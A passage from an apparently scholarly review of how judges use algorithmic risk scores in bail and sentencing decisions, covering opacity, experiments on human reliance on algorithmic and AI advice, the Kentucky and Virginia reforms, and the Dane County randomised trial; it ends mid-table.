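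To avoid double counting, the judge has to know what the score contains. The PSA's published table shows this, and so shows where the judge can legitimately look at the record again. For example, the PSA gives one point whether a defendant has one misdemeanor conviction or a dozen, so a judge who is more worried by the dozen is using information that the score lacks. With COMPAS, the judge can't tell what information the score lacks. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments*, from the professional association for pretrial services agencies, objects that the company withholds the factors, their weights and the detailed validation results. A prior record may also matter for reasons other than prediction, such as punishment at sentencing, and weighing it for those reasons is not double counting.

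### Relevance to the legal question

Judges are best equipped to decide whether a prediction is legally relevant, because they can do so by reading the statute. In Dane County, the law tied cash bail to court appearance, but the framework would have recommended cash bail for the hypothetical 22-year-old only because of a score of 5 for new arrests. A commissioner could see from the labels on the report that this score was for new arrests, not court appearance.

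Sometimes the label is too coarse. A statute may be aimed at people who flee, while the PSA's outcome also includes people who forgot their court date. "Danger" may mean a threat to a particular witness or the chance of any new arrest. Gouldin (2024), a law review article that covers bail reform, lists violence and nonappearance among the concepts to be defined when the law sets its pretrial goals. Until a legislature or a court defines them, even a perfectly accurate score can predict a different outcome from the one the judge has to consider.

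### Three sources of opacity

Critics often call risk scores black boxes. A judge may fail to understand a score for three separate reasons: the maker keeps the formula secret, the formula is too complicated to follow, or the judge lacks the statistical training to interpret the result.

COMPAS is secret, but it is fairly simple if the outsiders who tried to reconstruct it are right. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a complex tool, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other example of advanced machine learning in use for criminal risk assessment. A judge given a printout of every tree would have full disclosure but still could not trace why one defendant scored higher than another.

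Publishing the PSA's formula removed the secrecy, but the formula is easy to follow because of its design. Its researchers apparently estimated the weights with a standard regression and then rounded them to whole numbers so that staff could add them up. If they had built a random forest instead, it would have been complex even after they published it.

Publishing a simple scoring table doesn't help a judge interpret the score. A commissioner can add up four points, look up the conversion and confirm that the failure-to-appear score is 4. The table doesn't show how many people with a 4 miss court in Dane County, how that number depends on the base rate, or how uncertain it is. Someone with statistical training would know to ask for this information, but a judge without that training may feel that confirming the addition is enough to assess the score.

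### Why experience teaches judges little about the tool

Even after seeing thousands of scores, a judge may get too little feedback to learn how far to trust them. Weather forecasters learn from experience because they find out the next day whether it rained. A bail judge may learn of a missed hearing weeks later, or never, if another judge has the case by then. When the judge detains someone, no one can observe what that person would have done if released. The PSA's developers met the same obstacle, which researchers call the selective labels problem. APPR reports that they collected 1.5 million cases and could use only about half, because in the rest the person had been detained or the data were incomplete.

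The outcomes a judge sees are a skewed sample. A judge who releases only the most promising high-scoring defendants, and chooses well, will see them do better than their scores predicted and may conclude that the tool overstates risk. Effective supervision would create the same impression. News coverage skews the picture the other way, because reporters cover a murder by a released defendant but not the fact that a detained defendant would have come to court.

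Judges would learn slowly even from prompt and complete feedback, because each case gives only a yes or a no. Suppose a judge wants to know whether a certain score means a 20 or a 30 per cent risk and has released 50 people with that score. The judge should expect about 10 failures at 20 per cent and about 15 at 30 per cent, but chance commonly moves either number by about three, so a count of 12 or 13 fits both. Violence is so rare in Cook County that the judge would have to release about 100 flagged people to expect a single case of it.

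### Green and Chen's experiments

Two experiments published in 2019 tested how well people can assess a score while using it. For the earlier one, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk assessment from the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released before trial. It used age, type of offence and past arrests, convictions and missed hearings, and its AUC was 0.67, close to that of the PSA and COMPAS. They then recruited 554 members of the public online. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that the person would miss court or be arrested again. Some participants saw the algorithm's estimate and the others did not. Their pay depended on a score for each prediction:

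1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30 per cent therefore scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if the defendant appeared in court and was not arrested.

Participants without the algorithm averaged 0.756, those with it 0.786, and the algorithm alone 0.807. At a threshold of 50 per cent, their false positive rates were 17.7, 14.8 and 10.1 per cent respectively. Participants did better with the advice, but most would have done better still by copying it.

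Participants were also poor at assessing how well they or the algorithm had done. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform. Their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on their 25 defendants, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. This second result is less surprising given that nobody had told them what the defendants went on to do, which a judge doesn't know at the time of a hearing either.

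Participants also used the same scores differently for Black and white defendants. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the average guess of people working without it, seeing the estimate moved predictions 68 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants, a relative difference of 25.9 per cent. Participants went above the algorithm's estimate in 30 per cent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 per cent about white defendants, a relative difference of 36.4 per cent.

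Double counting explains part of this. Participants tended to go above the algorithm's score for defendants who were young, faced a violent charge, or had more arrests, more convictions or an earlier missed hearing, all of which the algorithm had already taken into account. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, and once Green and Chen controlled for such differences, race had no significant association with departures from the score. So a person who pays no attention to race can still widen a racial gap by counting the record twice. But race was directly associated with the algorithm's upward influence, so double counting is not the whole explanation.

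Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether a better presentation would help. They had 1,156 people predict pretrial outcomes and 732 predict loan defaults, with 40 cases each. One group worked without the algorithm and another saw its estimate alone. The remaining groups saw the estimate with one change:

- The form already had the algorithm's estimate filled in as the answer.
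- Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the estimate and could revise.
- An explanation listed the facts that had pushed the estimate up or down.
- Participants learned the true outcome after each case.

In the pretrial task, people's average performance score was 0.750 without the algorithm and 0.774 when they saw only its estimate, while the algorithm itself scored 0.803. Making their own prediction first raised people's average to 0.782 and reduced the racial gap in the algorithm's upward influence by 81.5 per cent. Green and Chen had thought that explanations might prevent double counting, but the explanations did not significantly improve performance.

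Feedback lowered the average to 0.751, no better than having no algorithm. After seeing the first yes-or-no outcome, many participants began to predict 0 or 100 per cent, as though they were meant to guess the outcome rather than estimate its probability. Feedback may work better for other tasks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect that it explains why laypeople did unusually well in an experiment by Dressel and Farid. But participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy in any of Green and Chen's conditions, even when they knew how all 40 cases had turned out.

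The participants were laypeople who read a few lines about each defendant and heard from no lawyers. Judges have more experience and more at stake, and Green and Chen say that only research with practitioners can establish whether they behave the same way. Still, given these experiments, the burden of proof is on anyone who assumes, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *Loomis*, that a judge's discretion will correct a bad score. The participants struggled mainly because they lacked information about the tool's performance, which legal training does not provide.

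### Whether explanations help people detect wrong advice

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, so the 2019 result on explanations might no longer hold. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that an explanation helps when it points to something the reader can check.

The study closest to a court's work concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check that a company suing over a debt has met more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links its answer to highlighted passages in the case file. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students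 with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided. The recommendations always came with citations, so the experiment could not isolate the citations' effect.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested the effect of explanations separately from the effect of the advice. They gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right about six times in ten. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer found the correct one 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. People with explanations also accepted more of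 the AI's correct answers. But in an experiment with visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. A reader can follow a written argument and find the step that fails, which is probably harder with a verbal account of a visual pattern. Even on the logic questions, people with explanations failed to find the correct answer more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Each group also had only 20 people.

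Results from other tasks are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices. Explanations led them to follow correct advice more often but did not help them reject wrong advice. Participants who saw that the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications followed its advice more, although the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two readings agreed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people checking factual claims considered explanations useful but relied on wrong advice as much with them as without. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's suggestion 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell right suggestions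 from wrong ones, but not well.

Explanations can have other purposes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that laypeople made fairer parole decisions when explanations drew attention to fairness. Deciding more fairly is a different skill from noticing that a prediction about one prisoner is wrong.

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) discusses research by Vasconcelos and colleagues that may account for the pattern. They found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer sufficiently easier to verify, or when people have enough incentive to engage with the task. A default judgment meets the first condition because the reader can look up the date of the last payment. A risk score meets it only in part. If an explanation lists two missed hearings and a pending charge, the judge can check both, but no document in the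 file shows whether those facts make the risk 33 per cent rather than 20. An explanation of a score can therefore reveal a wrong input and may help the judge avoid double counting, but it can't show that the tool predicts well.

### Whether reliability is enough

Some people think judges don't need to understand a risk score if it has a proven record. Courts already accept results from breath-alcohol machines that few judges could explain, because the machines have a record of being accurate. People who hold this view add that human judges are opaque too, since nobody can inspect a judge's mind and the reasons a judge gives may not be the ones that decided the case.

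The evidence on judges supports that last point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants, and Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) summarises two other experiments with professional judges. In Spamann and Klöhn's, judges were more inclined than law students to favour a sympathetic defendant and less influenced by precedent. In Klerman and Spamann's, judges again paid little attention to the law, although sympathy didn't sway them. If applied consistently, a rule that bars a score because nobody can trace the reasoning behind it would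 also bar many judges' intuitions.

The comparison with a breath test is weaker. A breath test measures something already true of the driver, and a blood sample can confirm it. A risk score gives the frequency of an event in a group, so no second test can confirm it for one person. Most scores also lack the required record, given their modest AUCs and the shortage of calibration studies. With good local evidence, a judge could reasonably rely on a tool's figures without knowing how it computed them, but that evidence would show only whether the tool predicts well. In the San Francisco case, even a perfectly validated formula would have given the wrong result because somebody had entered the wrong fact.

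The opposing view starts from the judge's duty to give reasons and answer for them. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* argues that legal decisions need justifications that other people can contest and defeat, and that a list of each feature's contribution is no substitute. A reason can serve as such a justification even if it is not what moved the judge. If a judge sets cash bail because the defendant missed two hearings, the defence can reply that the court sent both notices to an old address, and a higher court can decide whether that matters. If the reason is "the score is 5", the defence can check the inputs and the addition but can say little about why a 5 should mean jail.

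This argument has its own weakness. If stated reasons often differ from the real ones, a judge who was swayed by the score can cite the missed hearings and never mention the score. The reasons that the judge is required to give would then hide the score's influence from the defence. Giving reasons also doesn't make a prediction accurate, and a judge's well-argued prediction about a defendant may be less accurate than the algorithm's.

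The two views conflict less than they seem to. A judge can give a reason that relies on a score, such as "a third of people with this score in this county miss court, and I consider that too many to release without supervision". The defence can dispute the figure, argue that this defendant differs from the group, or say that a third is acceptable. The judge can answer these objections without knowing how the algorithm works internally. But the judge does need the local rate, which a standard PSA score doesn't provide, and a legal basis for treating that risk as grounds for supervision.

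## How judges respond to scores and recommendations

A judge who receives a score can follow it, ignore it, or use it as protection against criticism. Court records rarely show which the judge did. If an instrument recommends release for 100 people and the judge releases 80 of them, the judge may have followed the advice, or may have ignored it and released the same 80 people anyway. In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, cited in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), 79 per cent of judges reported that their decisions always or often matched the recommendations of pretrial instruments. Researchers can't tell from that figure how many decisions the advice changed. They would need to compare those decisions with decisions in similar cases where judges had no advice.

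### Following a recommendation: bail in Kentucky

Kentucky provides such a comparison because its judges had scores before they had recommendations. *Who decides?*, McKay's (2025) article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points from March 2011. Being arrested while another case was pending added 7 points. Having no verified local address, an earlier misdemeanor conviction, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse each added 2. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" range of 6 to 13. One more point, for having no verified means of support, would have made the same defendant "high" risk. A court officer described the case to the judge by telephone and could mention the risk level, but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

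In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only about a third of cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 points, instead of below 14.

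Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law. Before the law, 31 per cent of decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants were lenient (release without money bail). That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which served as the comparison group.

The recommendation may not have caused all of this increase. The same law required judges to consider the risk level, which some of them may not have done before. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, lenient decisions were 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges treated "moderate" and "high" differently and partly because more of the people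 just above the line had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

A further correction uses the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The gap in lenient decisions across that line was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. Adjusting for the other 20 per cent puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges made lenient decisions for 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14, so Albright reports the effect as a 30 to 40 per cent increase in marginal cases.

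The percentage makes the change sound larger than it was. Of 100 defendants near the cutoff, about 16 would have avoided money bail without the recommendation, and 21 or 22 did with it. The judges overrode the advice for nearly all the rest.

### Why new information does not explain the change

A judge who already knows that a defendant is at moderate risk learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation to release them. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, the Kentucky law should have had no effect. Albright argues that it had one because the recommendation made a mistake less damaging for the judge.

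In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected damage to their own reputation from each choice:

- Money bail: the chance that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by the cost to the judge of having detained someone.
- Release: the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again, multiplied by the cost to the judge of having been lenient.

Suppose that money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3, so the expected loss is 1.5. Release has a 20 per cent chance of leading to misconduct, which the judge counts as a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 2 and the judge sets money bail. Suppose the legislature then recommends release, and the judge can expect to share the blame for any misconduct. If this reduces the loss from misconduct to 6, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2 and the judge chooses release,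 even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 20 per cent.

McKay points out that only lenient mistakes become visible. Judges therefore already have a reason to be harsh, which a recommendation of release partly offsets.

People charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors provide a good test of the theory that recommendations change decisions by informing judges. Judges could see without an instrument that these people were low risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. So the recommendation probably affected decisions in some other way.

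It is less clear that the recommendation worked by reducing blame. The law also made clear to judges what the legislature wanted, and it required them to give a reason for setting money bail, which took slightly more effort. Judges who deferred to the legislature, or who wanted to keep the phone call short, would have changed their decisions in the same direction. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with judges facing smaller consequences for errors, and otherwise relies on anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people because the law forced them to.

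In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) also found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient decisions between Black and white defendants with identical scores. The main cause was that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so the statewide gap could grow even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. The 2025 version leaves this finding out of its abstract and conclusions, although an earlier study of the same reform by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson had suggested a similar result.

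### Following a score: felony sentences in Virginia

Virginia's judges use risk scores in sentencing, where predicting conduct is only part of their job. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that higher scores led to longer felony sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac call this a "reshuffling" and found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. The legislature had wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, not longer sentences for everyone else.

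Judges remained lenient toward young defendants despite their scores, which partly explains the disappointing result on reoffending. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to have high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of disagreement about goals for bad prediction.

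In a simulation of judges who followed every recommendation, the largest change was a rise in the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 relative to older defendants. Racial disparities might also have grown slightly. In practice, the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants in the courts that seemed to use the scores most.

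Yi-Jen "Ian" Ho, a management scholar at Tulane University, reports a more favourable finding. Among offenders for whom an instrument recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14 per cent reoffended when the judge followed the recommendation, compared with almost 26 per cent when the judge incarcerated them instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending. The two percentages alone don't establish this, because judges may have jailed people in whom they noticed signs of danger that the instrument missed. Those people would have reoffended more often wherever they served their sentences.

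### Ignoring the advice

Judges in Virginia also often set recommendations aside. The state's Nonviolent Risk Assessment identifies low-risk drug and property offenders who could have an alternative to jail or prison. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found that 46 per cent of the offenders assessed in 2016 scored as low risk, and 42 per cent of those low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence. The rates varied widely between judges and between judicial circuits.

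Garrett and Monahan then surveyed the state's judges. A strong majority agreed in principle that sentencing in these cases should consider the risk of reoffending. A sizable minority were very uncomfortable with risk assessment. One of them paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges did not fully realise that the assessment was available, which Garrett and Monahan attributed to an almost complete lack of training.

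A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment, which makes the 58 per cent hard to interpret. A judge who believed the score but had no treatment programme available would look the same in the data as one who ignored the worksheet. The 42 per cent is ambiguous too, since some of those offenders would have received an alternative sentence without any score.

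Interviews can distinguish between some of these reasons. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced early in the pandemic to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing".

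They had practical reasons for this. After years of criticism at public hearings, the state's sentencing commission had removed the instrument's most controversial features, including the display of the risk score. For low- and high-risk defendants, the instrument now only encouraged the judge to order more information, usually a presentence report. Pruss found that in many counties these reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. In others they already included a different risk score. A report could also take 60 days, during which a low-risk defendant might wait in jail for a minor sentence. One judge refused to keep someone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

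Some judges did not know where the recommendation was supposed to appear. Most worried about racial bias or about failing to consider the defendant as an individual, but Pruss considers these secondary reasons. Even judges who described themselves as cheerleaders for risk assessment dismissed this instrument. Most of the judges she interviewed wanted more data at sentencing, and over half wanted more useful information, such as which interventions work best in drug cases. Her sample was small, but the commission's early analysis also found that the instrument had no effect.

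Elsewhere, judges' resistance has had more to do with status. Esthappan describes research by the sociologist Angèle Christin in a southern county where judges also effectively ignored risk scores, which they saw as a way of monitoring them and taking the skill out of their work.

Lawyers can be just as hard to persuade, even when the prediction is meant to help their side. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy, Stevenson and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted clients' sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

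Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons. The defenders were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted the benefit would be worth the trouble. The software's design also raised ethical questions that reduced their trust. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had about the case, even though it predicted better without that information. Judges could easily distrust a risk score for the same reason.

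### Using the score as protection

A judge can also decide first and then look for support in the score. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, 44 per cent of those who handled pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

The judges invoked scores selectively, to justify punitive measures. Esthappan traces this to conflicting pressures. Judges had heavy caseloads and few resources. The law required them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions, and the public might blame them for whatever happened next. A judge who wants to impose a curfew or a cash bond can point to a high score, which takes less time than a detailed explanation and looks more neutral than a personal impression. When the score is low,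 a judge who wants the same restrictions can cite the charge instead.

If judges use scores in this way, the advice may change their stated reasons more than their decisions. A researcher who counted how often decisions matched high scores would then overestimate the scores' influence. It is hard to tell from interviews how often this happens, because judges may not know, or may not want to admit, that they decided before looking at the score.

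In Kentucky, political cover seems to have made judges more lenient, while in Esthappan's courts it supported harsher measures. These findings are compatible because the Kentucky recommendation only ever favoured release, so it could protect only judges who released people. A score that can come out high or low can protect both harsh and lenient decisions, and judges have more to fear from the public when they are lenient. Twenty-nine states elect their trial judges, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Roadblock to Reform*, and a judge seen as soft on crime can lose the job.

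Going against a high score may be especially risky for officials. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man whose low bail did not match his risk assessment later committed a lethal crime. Esthappan cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges more often departed from the scores in order to be harsher after police had arrested another released defendant in the area for a violent crime. The earlier arrest gave the judges no information about the person in front of them, but it may well have reminded them of the possible consequences of a mistake.

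### What makes one response more likely than another

How the advice arrives seems to matter a great deal. Following it was easiest in Kentucky, where the officer gave the recommendation during the call in which the judge decided, and the judge had to say something to depart from it. In the other two settings, the easiest course was to ignore the advice. A Pennsylvania judge had to find the recommendation and then order a report before learning anything useful, and the public defenders had to interrupt their normal work to use the software.

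Judges also need to be able to act on the advice. Kentucky's judges could release someone without money bail at no expense to the court, but a Virginia judge who wanted to keep an offender out of prison might have no suitable programme available. Judges also need to accept the goal behind the advice. Virginia's scores had less influence where they conflicted with an established belief about young people's responsibility.

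Advice that judges follow at first may later lose its effect. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In Kentucky, according to Esthappan's account of Stevenson's research, use of the instrument rose sharply and then fell equally sharply as administrators' initial support faded. Albright's data end in June 2013, two years after the law took effect, so they may reflect the period when the reform's effect was strongest.

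These courts differed in many ways, including the type of decision and the local politics, so we can't tell from the studies how much each condition contributed. The pattern does suggest that a court can't predict how its judges will respond to a tool from the tool's accuracy. The public defenders ignored a tool that was more accurate than they were, and Kentucky's judges changed their decisions even though the predictions they received had not improved.

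### Whether judges defer blindly

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that algorithmic advice has had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find no sign in the available studies of the automation bias that many lawyers worry about, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. They point to the high rate of overrides, the declining influence of scores in Virginia and the null result of the randomised trial in Dane County. Laboratory results are similar. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases.

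In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration with an instrument were 63 per cent of the odds without one (an odds ratio of 0.63). In a court that incarcerated 40 per cent of defendants, this would lower the rate to about 30 per cent. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would reduce a rate of 30 per cent to about 27. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe these reductions as small, though they are not obviously so. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

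Albright's study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not list, complicates their conclusion that the effect is "at most modest". An increase of about 5 percentage points in marginal cases is modest. But the broader estimate of 15 points applies to about 90 per cent of Kentucky's cases, which would mean about 135 more people released without money bail for every 1,000 cases overall. That estimate may include some effect of making judges consider the risk levels. "At most modest" seems right for scores that judges may use as they like, but it seems to understate the effect of a recommendation backed by a legislature, at least in its first two years.

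Even a large effect would not prove automation bias. A judge might release someone because the legislature will share the blame, without believing the algorithm. A small average effect doesn't rule out automation bias either, because a judge could ignore most scores and accept the rest without thinking.

The best test is what judges do when the advice is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl came close to running this test with sentencing guidelines, an older kind of advice in which officials calculate a recommended sentence from a worksheet. As Albright recounts, they compared cases in which somebody had made a mistake in the calculation. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences, so the judges missed some of the errors even though they had discretion and access to the facts of the case. Judges in general clearly do not obey algorithms, but they may still fail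 to catch a particular mistake, and a study that measures only average effects would not show this.

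## A randomised test of one judge with and without recommendations

A judge who changes a decision because of a score may be correcting a mistake or making one. To tell which, a researcher has to know what the defendant would have done if released. Nobody can observe this for defendants who were detained, which is the same selective labels problem that the PSA's developers faced.

Researchers can't infer what detained people would have done if released by looking at released people with identical records, because the judge may have detained them for a reason that the records don't show. They also can't count only the mistakes they can observe, because a judge who detained everyone would then appear to make none.

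The problem was slightly different in Dane County, because the commissioner chose between a signature bond and cash bail. Some people paid the cash and went free, so the county knows how they behaved with money at stake but not how they would have behaved on a signature bond, which is closer to what the PSA predicts.

### How the trial worked

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the assessors calculated a PSA for every one. The commissioner received the printout, with the scores, the DMF's recommendation and the criminal history behind them, only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors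 could not steer a case into either group.

In both groups the commissioner had the police officer's sworn statement and heard from the lawyers. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, handled the vast majority of the hearings, so the trial mostly compared his own decisions with and without the recommendations. Other studies rely instead on the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. The trial covered only people who were still in custody at their first appearance, which excluded those who had already paid a standard bail for a misdemeanor or whom police had sent home with a citation.

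Random assignment mattered because the county was making other changes at the time. Greiner and colleagues list a new rule that cut the median wait for a hearing from 64.5 hours to 47.7, an end to automatic drug testing, and text-message reminders of court dates. Comparing the years before and after the PSA would have mixed the effects of these changes with its own effect, whereas in the trial both groups experienced them.

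### Why the unknown cases cancel out

The commissioner could make two kinds of mistake. He could give a signature bond to someone who went on to have a new arrest, or require cash bail from someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind. The misclassification rate includes both, so nobody can calculate it for either group, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the difference between the two groups' rates can be calculated.

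Take an invented example with 100 people in each group:

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 20 | 18 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 55 | 59 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 23 |

Suppose that 70 people in every 100 would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Because the county assigned cases at random, this number is the same in both groups, apart from chance. In the group without the printout, 55 of the 70 received a signature bond, so the other 15 got cash bail. In the group with the printout, 59 of the 70 received a signature bond and 11 got cash bail. The commissioner therefore made 20 + 15 = 35 mistakes without the printout and 18 + 11 = 29 with it, a difference of six.

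Nobody knows that the true number is 70, but the difference doesn't depend on it:

| People who would have no new arrest | Mistakes without the printout | Mistakes with the printout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 18 + 1 = 19 | −6 |
| 70 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 18 + 11 = 29 | −6 |
| 80 | 20 + 25 = 45 | 18 + 21 = 39 | −6 |

The unknown number enters both groups' totals in the same way, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Let *a* be the share of all cases that end in a signature bond and a new arrest, and *b* the share that end in a signature bond and no new arrest. With the subscript 1 for the group with the printout and 0 for the group without it, the change in the misclassification rate is

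(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)

In the example, this is (18 − 20) − (59 − 55) = −6 per 100. A county that considers needless cash bail twice as bad as a release followed by an arrest can multiply the second bracket by two.

This solves only part of the selective labels problem. The trial can show whether the printout made the commissioner more or less accurate, but not whether his error rate was 25 or 45 per cent.

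### What changed when the commissioner saw the recommendation

The latest version of the analysis, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in September 2025, covers 1,891 cases, one for each person's first arrest in the study. Since the assessors had calculated a recommendation in every case, it is possible to see how often the commissioner agreed with recommendations he had never seen:

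| Recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Without the printout, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 510 + 149 = 659 of 943 cases, or 69.9 per cent. With it, his decision matched in 543 + 173 = 716 of 948, or 75.5 per cent. The rise of about 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the agreement was present without the printout.

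The printout changed which people received cash bail more than it changed how many did. The commissioner gave 705 signature bonds in each group. When the recommendation was a signature bond, seeing it reduced his use of cash bail from 15 to 11 per cent of cases. When the recommendation was cash bail, seeing it reduced his use of signature bonds from 57 per cent of cases, but he still gave them in 48 per cent.

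These changes did not make his decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on the misclassification rate for new arrests, on either kind of mistake, or within any of the sex and race groups they examined. They also found no significant evidence that he rejected the PSA's recommendations in the right cases, whether it had recommended cash bail or a signature bond.

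The published estimates appear only in a chart, but the counts in Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same 1,891 cases show roughly how large they are. The later paper uses slightly updated data, so the figures won't match exactly.

| Share of all cases | Without the printout | With the printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
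| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

The change in the misclassification rate is −1.1 − 0.7, or about 1.7 points fewer mistakes when calculated from unrounded figures. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues give a standard error of 3.6 points for the later analysis in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 9 points fewer mistakes to about 5 points more. The same calculation for new violent arrests gives 2 points more mistakes, which could also be due to chance.

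### Letting an algorithm decide alone

The trial had no group in which an algorithm made the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how an algorithm would have done, because they knew what it would have recommended in each case. They compared three hypothetical rules with the commissioner working without the printout:

| Who or what decides | Result for new arrests |
|---|---|
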